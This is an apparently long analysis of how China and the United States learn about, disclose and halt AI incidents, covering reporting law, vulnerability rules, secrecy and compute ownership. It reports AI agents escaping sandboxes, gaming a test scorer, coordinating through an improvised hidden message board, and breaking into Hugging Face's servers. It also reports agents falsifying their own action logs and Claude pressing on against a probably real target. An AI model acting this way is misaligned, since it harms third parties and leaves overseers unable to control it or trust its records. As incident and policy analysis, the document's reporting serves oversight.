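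| Everyone else, including most AI companies | To the provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour |

If a company in Hangzhou notices a serious incident, Beijing should know within five hours. The first report can be brief, but the company must add its analysis of the cause within 24 hours. A full account, including who was to blame, is due within 30 days of the incident's end. Late or false reports that cause significant harm bring heavier penalties, while a company that reports properly and limits the damage may escape punishment. Local officials had no such incentive to pass on bad news during SARS and COVID-19. But most reports still go through the province, and provincial officials interfered with COVID-19 case reports in January 2020.

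The measures define an incident as something that harms networks, information systems or data and so affects the country, society or the economy. An agent wrecking hospital records would clearly qualify. A model escaping its test environment without damaging anything probably wouldn't, and neither would the discovery that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025, imposes a broader duty. A provider that finds security defects, vulnerabilities "or other risks" in its product must act immediately, inform users promptly and report to the regulator (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The phrase "other risks" might cover dangerous behaviour by a model, but the law sets no deadline in hours. Fines reach 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) if critical infrastructure loses its main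 functions. In the amendments, the legislature also promised stronger monitoring of AI risks but did not add a duty to report them.

### Software flaws and the Ministry of State Security

A separate rule covers software flaws that hackers can use to break into the systems running the software. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued it in July 2021, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists it as current law. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it, unless the authorities agree. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except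 the maker.

Some of this is normal practice, since publishing a flaw before a repair exists helps attackers. The two-day deadline is more contentious. A repair can take weeks, and until users install it, the state knows about a weakness that most of them don't. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called the deadline the most troubling part of the rule. Katie Moussouris, who helped create the industry that pays researchers for finding flaws, worried that a central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves.

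*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) provides the best published evidence that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) benefits from reports of software flaws. The industry ministry has to share the reports with the police and the national computer emergency centre, which runs a database whose partners can see reports before publication. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. The MSS can therefore see the flaws early, but this access doesn't prove that it uses them for attacks.

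The MSS also runs its own database. Cary and Del Rosso count 151 security companies that supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical, and they think the ministry almost certainly assesses these for offensive use. This supply comes from partnerships and began before the 2021 rule. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, found signs that the ministry influenced what the database published. Their company, Recorded Future, later found that someone had altered details of past entries.

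Leaked files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor, provide similar evidence. According to Lawfare, its employees believed that provincial security agencies passed on flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, for contractors to use. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the reporting rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support disclosing flaws to product makers, including foreign ones. The rules do support such disclosure, but that doesn't address the complaint about who else receives the flaws.

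None of this evidence traces a single flaw from a company's report to an MSS attack. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and thought the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso accept that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The MSS can very likely see many of the reports, and it is fairly likely to have used some of them, since it conducts most of China's cyberespionage, according to USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022).

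Less information about security flaws has meanwhile left China. The emergency centre published fewer flaws in its database after September 2021, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems, probably because it now waits until they are repaired. One foreign company that reported its flaws to the industry ministry said it received none in return and saw a sharp fall in reports from China, according to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes how Chinese teams dominated international hacking contests until 2018, when the government stopped them from taking part abroad.

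### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The rule had its first well-known test within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. This free program records what other software does, and companies worldwide had built it into their products. The flaw let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record a short piece of text. Apache prepared a fix, and the flaw became public on 9 December. The industry ministry said it learned of the flaw that day from another organisation, 15 days after Apache did.

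On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on threats. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

The rule lets researchers inform a foreign maker, so Alibaba was entitled to tell Apache about the Log4j flaw. Its offence was failing to tell the ministry as well, though it is debatable whether it had to. According to Duan and Xie's summary, the two-day deadline binds the maker of a product, while an outsider who finds a flaw is only encouraged to report it. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the suspension that finders must report too. Alibaba may also have had extra duties as a partner, or as a company whose own products contained Log4j.

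The penalty was mild, with no fine and no interruption to Alibaba's services. But it showed Chinese security teams that the ministry expects early notice even when the written rule is unclear. An engineer who found that a Chinese model could defeat a safety tool used by foreign laboratories would keep that in mind. If the weakness counted as a software flaw, the engineer could warn the tool's maker but not the other laboratories using it.

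### Keeping an incident from the public

Officials have several legal ways to keep an incident secret. The most powerful is the State Secrets Law, which covers some science and technology as well as defence. A 2024 revision added "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. Giving state secrets to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment. Under the CAC's reporting measures, incidents that involve state secrets go through separate channels, so an accident at a laboratory working for the army might never be reported through the ordinary system. Secrecy rules can be relaxed, as in 2005, when China stopped treating the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets.

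Censorship is faster because it needs no decision about secrecy. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC can order platforms to delete prohibited information and have foreign sources of it blocked. Prohibited information includes false claims that disrupt economic or social order. In the first hours of an AI incident, nobody could prove what happened, so an accurate warning might look false. With the State Council's approval, officials can also restrict communications across a whole region.

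China has already censored discussion of a large digital incident. In summer 2022, an anonymous seller offered personal records of about a billion people, apparently copied from a Shanghai police database. The social network Weibo blocked hashtags about the leak, and the authorities did not publicly confirm it. The newer rules would require such a leak to be reported quickly to the CAC, but they don't require the CAC to publish the report.

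Under the Cybersecurity Law, anyone, including a company's staff, has the right to report dangerous conduct to the authorities, who must keep the person's identity secret. The law offers no similar protection to someone who goes to a journalist or a foreign laboratory. The clearest examples of pressure on insiders involve doctors, such as those silenced by Wuhan's police and hospitals in 2020, so it is uncertain how AI companies would behave. Officials can also apply pressure through the travel limits on some AI researchers.

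The public also has no obvious place to look up past incidents. The CAC's measures set up a hotline, a website and other ways to submit reports, but no public register of them. China has no well-known counterpart to the OECD's AI incident monitor either. Without such a record, a Chinese hospital can't easily check whether its AI supplier has had the same failure elsewhere.

The law favours secrecy in some respects, but it also requires officials to promptly issue warnings that concern the public, and companies to tell users if their personal data leaks. But the officials who decide what concerns the public may also be responsible for the failure.

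### What outsiders can find out

In August 2026 the public learned, without any help from China, that the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had escaped a closed test environment during a trial of its cybersecurity skills. Accounts differ on who discovered the escape. The Straits Times mentions only the UK AI Security Institute, whose test environment it was, and OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in Britain. But RANE's *China Moonshot AI Escapes Sandbox During Testing* (2026) and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* both credit Frontier Security, an American organisation that was using the British institute's software. Frontier Security should get the credit because it announced the finding on 5 August.

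The escape was much less serious than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. A configuration mistake in the test software let the model reach the internet, and Engadget notes that the model did not break into anyone else's systems. The mistake was not Moonshot's, so the case provides little evidence about the company's own precautions. It matters here because neither Moonshot nor Beijing controlled when the finding became public.

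Open weights make this kind of discovery easier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the model's hacking abilities. Once weights are public, anyone with enough computers can repeat such a test, and the developer can't withdraw the evidence. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards anticipate outside researchers testing and auditing open models.

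Foreign users are another check on concealment. A company that sells access abroad can't suddenly change or withdraw a model without customers noticing, and they can discuss it on websites that Chinese censors don't control. Both checks would weaken if more Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba did with its large Qwen 4 model, or stopped serving foreign users.

Outside tests can show what a released model is able to do, but not what an earlier version did on the company's own machines, and few people inside China could find that out either. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that many of China's best technical experts work at private research institutes with no right to inspect a company's records. They also report that officials from the CAC and the economic planning agency have visited laboratories to discuss limiting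 the release of the most advanced models. Beijing may therefore learn more from the companies through unpublished conversations than the formal rules suggest.

### Would Beijing hide a serious incident?

Beijing's ability to hide a serious AI incident would depend on where the harm occurs, so the common claim that it would hide one is too simple. The percentages below are rough judgements.

An accident inside a laboratory would be the easiest to conceal, because it would have no victims and the reporting measures might not apply. The company would want to protect its investors and its permission to release models. Officials would want to avoid alarming the public or showing a rival what the model could do. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. This is weak evidence of concealment, since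 a company can have good reasons to keep a dangerous test private.

Alibaba, however, voluntarily disclosed an incident around the beginning of 2026. Its researchers reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had, during training, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. But the incident was minor, and the researchers could present it as an engineering problem they had solved. If a near miss were serious enough to frighten the leadership, there is perhaps a 15% chance that the company or the government would publicly acknowledge it within a month.

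Harm inside China would be harder to hide if it were sudden and visible. Beijing could not deny that patients had died in several hospitals, and it would want credit for the rescue. But officials could still hide the cause, perhaps by calling the failure a technical fault or an attack, without naming the model or admitting that its developer had been warned. There is about a 50% chance that they would publicly identify an AI system as the cause within a month. Scattered harm would be easier to hide, because victims in different cities may not know about one another. After the Sanlu milk scandal, a court jailed Zhao Lianhai, a father who had brought affected families together through a website. Local officials would have the most to hide at this stage, and their habit of adjusting accident figures is a reason to distrust early totals.

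Harm abroad would be the hardest to conceal, because foreign police, companies and journalists would have their own evidence. Information from abroad has twice forced Beijing to respond, when New Zealand alerted it to Sanlu's contaminated milk and when Thailand confirmed a COVID-19 case. The affected government would probably know within a month that a Chinese model was involved (85%), possibly before Beijing did, because a developer such as Moonshot can't see what strangers do with downloaded copies of its model.

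Beijing would be more likely to dispute responsibility for an incident than to deny that it happened. It rejected American charges that i-Soon's staff had hacked on its behalf. If the incident involved an open-weight model, Beijing could blame whoever was running the copy, and sometimes it would be right. It would have more reason to cooperate if the same model also threatened Chinese systems, or if silence might lead other countries to ban Chinese AI.

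The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so even a company that wanted to help foreign investigators might have to wait. The investigators could identify the model within days and still wait months for the records needed to explain what it did.

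## Disclosure of AI incidents in the United States, compared with China

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and no AI law clearly required OpenAI to report it. A Chinese company that notices a serious incident on its network normally has four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office. American companies have published far more about their incidents than Chinese companies have, but largely by choice or because someone else had already found out.

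### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as critical, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

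The public will not see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly summary. It can choose to pass individual reports to the federal government. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

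It is unclear which companies the law covers, partly because coverage depends on computing power, which companies seldom disclose. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Brookings had estimated five to eight companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

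New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, as Zhang and colleagues note. But it covers the same narrow set of events as California's law, because it defines a critical safety incident in exactly the same way. Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition.

### Securities law and the gap in federal law

Since December 2023, listed companies have also had to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. As of July 2026, the rule covered Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI, which was still privately held. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so a listed company might not have to tell shareholders if its AI agent broke into someone else's server.

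Lee and Hedlin confirm that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't require it either. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

Several bills would fill part of the gap. The table gives their position in late November 2026, mostly from Broadband Breakfast.

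| Bill | Effect on disclosure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reports to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, except for incidents in structured tests | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Stalled; a sponsor has outlined changes but published no new text |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal incident reporting | Stalled |
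| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460 | Protection for staff who report dangers | In committee since May 2025 |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | Support for whistleblowers, among more than 20 other proposals | Introduced in April 2026; no committee vote |

Until Congress passes one of these bills, an American company may have to report an accident to the European Union before it reports it to the US federal government. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

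### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need. For these tests, it switches some safeguards off and puts each agent in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no open internet access. In one test, ExploitGym, agents must break into software in a specified way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible.

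The problems began during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one of them left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time.

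Another warning came on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A further warning followed on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) blames the company for missing some signals and failing to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

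On 8 July the agents rebuilt their message board and got back online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent was mainly responsible, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

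Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI system but said it did not know which model was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's systems led to a new investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its evidence. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers that day and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It stopped all training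 and use of the main model on 25 July.

OpenAI's first statement left out the warnings from May and June. OpenAI discussed some earlier events at a security conference and published an account with dates on 26 August, along with a shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The public therefore learned about the attack within days, but had to wait three months for a full account of the earliest warnings.

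### What the outside investigators found

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's own report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

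OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked another company to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answer, but thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for this, so the attack was unnecessary.

More worryingly, the agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An investigator who relied only on an agent's own logs could therefore be misled, a problem that inspectors of coal mines and chemical warehouses did not have.

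OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, and left out the company's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it isn't enough to determine what OpenAI's managers knew or whether they acted properly.

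### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's emergency office, told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so the attack could qualify only if the model had dangerously deceived its developer.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already doubted that the attack met all the conditions for that category. They thought it arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not expect an attack on a real company. They considered a materially higher risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet.

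They wrote in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the falsified records. METR's finding, which came out 16 days after Snow gave his answer, makes the deception condition easier to meet. The risk of catastrophe is still debatable because the damage was limited. But a company can hardly judge whether an incident reveals a greater risk before investigating it, and the government needs the report partly to find that out. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice first and details later, and basing the duty to report on whether an event is surprising or shows a security failure.

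State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious stake in saying so. OpenAI's leaders opposed the earlier bill, but the company now wants stronger rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Unofficial routes

With so little compulsory reporting, Americans have mostly learned about AI incidents in other ways.

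Victims can disclose an incident first, as Hugging Face did, but only if they notice the intrusion and have the skill to investigate it. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions with an AI model of its own choosing, which a small clinic or town council could not easily do.

Journalists can expose what a company has left out. In September, after OpenAI had published its long report, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

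Outside evaluators can explain an incident in detail, but they usually need the company's permission to see records that its staff can already see. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September over the dangers of AI, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Such protests make insiders' fears public, but not necessarily what has gone wrong inside a laboratory. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who take them to a newspaper.

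Courts and Congress have stronger powers but act more slowly. A judge can make a company hand over internal documents during a lawsuit, and a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for important records but have had little success so far.

### How long disclosure took

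The disclosure lag in the table runs from the event to the first public notice, except for the Medicare incident, where it ends at the notice to Australia's government. Where only the month of an event is available, the lag is a range.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | When others learned of it | Lag | What forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI did so on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI | The victim's own investigation |
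| Earlier internet access by OpenAI's agents | By 26 May | About 26 May | Full dated account on 26 August | 92 days | The later attack |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 24 July | Victims on 27 July; public on 30 July | 91–120 days | OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted a review |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | Australian government on 10 September | 72–101 days | Unclear |
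| Google's incident | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | 93–152 days | A press report |
| Hijacked German website | May | Unclear | Reuters report in September | More than three months | The press |

The first three rows are based on dated accounts by the companies involved. The other rows are less reliable because their dates are less exact and do not come from a company's own chronology.

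The Anthropic case shows that a long delay in disclosure does not necessarily mean concealment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood how a set of hacking exercises was configured. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach real systems and broke into those of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even after recognising that the target was probably real.

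Anthropic did not look for such breaches until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It then examined 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the following day, at least 85 days after the earliest breach. It informed the victims three days after finding the incidents and published its account after six. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the breaches.

A strict deadline would have shortened only those six days. But a rule like China's could have made a real difference in the Medicare incident, because between 10 and 40 days passed from its discovery in August to the notice to Canberra. It is less clear whether a deadline would have helped with OpenAI's early warnings. Staff saw the agents' behaviour in May, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it, and a deadline doesn't help much if a company doesn't recognise that it has something to report.

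### Who learns what in each country

| Audience | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National government | No specific duty to report AI incidents; it may learn from the news | The CAC should know within about five hours of a serious network incident |
| State or provincial authorities | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027, for a narrow class of events | Usually four hours |
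| Victims and users | Data-breach laws cover leaked personal information; other notice depends largely on the company | Companies must promptly tell users about product risks and leaks of their personal data |
| Public | Companies, victims and the press can publish without permission | Officials decide on warnings and can censor the rest |

American companies can therefore tell the public before the government knows. In its account, Anthropic says it told its partner, the victims and the operators of a software registry, but it doesn't mention notifying any government. In China, companies should tell the government first, and the public may never find out.

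If the Hugging Face attack had happened between two Chinese companies, the victim would probably have had to report it within hours, because the intruders had taken data and credentials from its production systems. The developer's duty to report would have been less clear until it connected its agents to the attack. Officials might also have had an earlier warning. OpenAI told the maker of its package service about a serious flaw on 6 July, and a Chinese maker would have had two days to report the flaw to the industry ministry. Officials could therefore have known about it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but they would not necessarily have known that a group of agents was exploiting it.

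If the incident had happened in China, the public might have learned very little about it. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position could not count on keeping a detailed article online if officials wanted the matter kept quiet. Without such an article, other developers would have had less reason to search their own records.

### Is the open system better?

The events after 21 July are the best evidence for openness. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three breaches that neither it nor the two victims it reached had detected. Meta soon disclosed a similar incident. Researchers outside the companies could compare the cases and point out, for instance, that OpenAI's agents had exploited a new flaw to break out, while Anthropic's had used access left open by mistake. A confidential report to one ministry would have produced the same benefit only if the ministry had quickly warned every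 other developer.

But the American system has weaknesses. Several disclosures took months, and in at least two cases the press had to intervene. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine. Companies that publish frank reports also attract more criticism than those that say nothing, which may make other companies less forthcoming. China's short deadlines would be more useful to an official trying to stop an ongoing attack, provided the company had noticed it and reported it honestly.

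The incidents of 2026 were also fairly easy to discuss in public because nobody had died and the agents were trying to pass a test. After a more serious event, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the theft of a military secret, federal officials would have good reasons to withhold some details. They could classify their own investigation and anything a company produced for them under a secret contract. The government could also ask a court, on national security grounds, to keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

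Even after a serious incident, the United States would be unlikely to become as closed as China. Classification does not normally cover what a private company learns from its own systems, and American courts very rarely stop a newspaper from publishing. A company might still keep quiet if officials asked, particularly if it needed their permission to restart a model. If an American model killed more than 30 people in the United States, there is perhaps an 85% chance that the public would know within a month that AI was the cause, compared with about 50% for a similar disaster in China. The chance of a detailed and reasonably independent technical account within six months would be closer to 40%.

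A serious near miss that stayed inside an American laboratory has perhaps a 30% chance of being publicly acknowledged within a month, only a little better than the 15% suggested for China. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, and outsiders found out only after the agents had attacked someone.

### How disclosure affects control

Public information about an incident can strengthen the case for state control. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. But the same information let critics spot the gap in the bill's coverage of internal tests. Companies can use publicity too, as Anthropic did when it disputed the export directive in June. How much this hastened the government's retreat is unclear, but officials had to defend their decision.

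Keeping information about an incident secret gives more power to whoever receives it. If only the CAC and the MSS know why a model failed, a Chinese developer can argue with them in private, but rival companies and independent scientists can't judge whether the government's order is too broad or too weak. An American company would be in a similar position if the government restricted its model on the basis of classified evidence. It could still go to court, but the judge might defer to evidence that the company's own engineers weren't allowed to see.

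## Computing power and state-ordered shutdown in both countries

Once a government knows which model has failed, its ability to stop the model depends on where the computers are, who owns them and who else has a copy of the weights. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and a few companies own most of it. China's compute is more scattered, but the state owns the electricity grid and the main telecom networks.

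### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China since 2022. The estimate is based on customs records and Chinese production. An Epoch AI estimate from May 2025 gave China 15%, but it measured clusters of AI chips rather than trade, so the two figures don't show that China's share fell.

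Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so a tenth would be about 1.7 million. China's official figure is close to that. CGTN (2026) reports that China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 does at the precision the Chinese figure uses, so China's capacity was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

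The two results are surprisingly close, but neither is exact. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two countries' largest sites differ even more than their totals. The American rows below come from a late November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's database, and the Chinese row comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November.

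| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

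Colossus 2 alone has about three-quarters as much compute as the official total for China in March. Horinger has less than 6% of Colossus 2's compute, though Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Epoch AI works largely from satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That edition, only weeks older, put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked it second. According to Epoch's *AI data centers*, the database covered about 44% of the world's AI compute in September, so Epoch may have missed Chinese sites larger than Horinger.

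### Who owns China's data centres

Since 2022 China's central government has tried to steer data centres towards eight national hubs under a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Compute". The plan was meant to use cheap land and electricity in the interior to serve the crowded coast. CGTN reports that the hubs now have more than 80% of national AI capacity.

Some of that 80% is outside the remote west. In *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick point out that only four of the eight hubs are remote: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Three of the others surround Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities of Guangdong, and the fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing. The leading provinces in a 2025 ranking by a state research institute were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all on or near the coast. A hub can also cover several provinces, so the computing power in the eight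 hubs could be spread across hundreds of buildings. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's count of nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation by late 2024, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

Ownership is mixed, and the official figures count compute by place rather than by owner, so each group's share is uncertain. The main owners are:

- Technology companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Baidu and Huawei are coming to dominate the business of renting out AI chips, and that state-owned enterprises and government-backed clouds increasingly use Huawei's chips.
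- State telecom companies. China Mobile has 12 large computing centres, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The telecom companies' clouds mainly serve the government and other state firms, not the leading AI developers.
- Local governments and their companies. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* counts more than 30 cities developing such centres, often with subsidies.

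The state's share may grow. China reportedly plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, in which the telecom companies could have a more central role (Tomás, *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*).

Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in early 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, and said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Chinese developers have since begun to lose access to rented American chips, although Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow such rentals, with some restrictions on users and uses. A Chinese company may therefore depend on compute that is physically outside China.

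### Who owns America's

Private companies own almost all the large American sites. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Unlike the 72% above, this figure measures ownership and includes the companies' sites in other countries.

The company that trains a model often does not own the data center it uses. Amazon owns the Indiana site that Anthropic uses, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. A shutdown order to Anthropic's hosts would therefore have to go to at least two companies.

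The American sites are spread across many states. Of the 99 sites that Epoch covers worldwide, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. American companies also run data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Their head offices can usually switch off those machines remotely, but a foreign government might object if its hospitals or banks depended on them.

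### Five places to stop a model

A shutdown order can go to the developer, the company hosting its computers, the electricity supplier, the network operators or anyone else who has the model's weights. The times below are rough judgements and don't include the time taken to decide to act.

| Where the order goes | Who acts in the United States | Who acts in China | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
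| The developer's service | The developer, under pressure or after an export order | The developer, on the CAC's order | Hours |
| The cloud host | The host, under its contract or a judge's warrant | The host, on an order from the CAC or police | Hours for a known account, days for a search |
| The building's electricity | The utility and anyone running generators on site | A state grid company and the site's operator | Minutes for the grid, possibly days with generators |
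| The network | The site and its carriers; the president has wider powers only in war or under threat of war | State-owned carriers, with State Council approval for a whole region | Hours |
| Copies held elsewhere | Each holder, then police and foreign governments | The same | Weeks, and perhaps never complete |

Some of these orders have a firmer legal basis than others. In the United States, communications and electricity law is poorly suited to an AI accident, for the reasons given in the earlier account of presidential powers.

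### The developer's service

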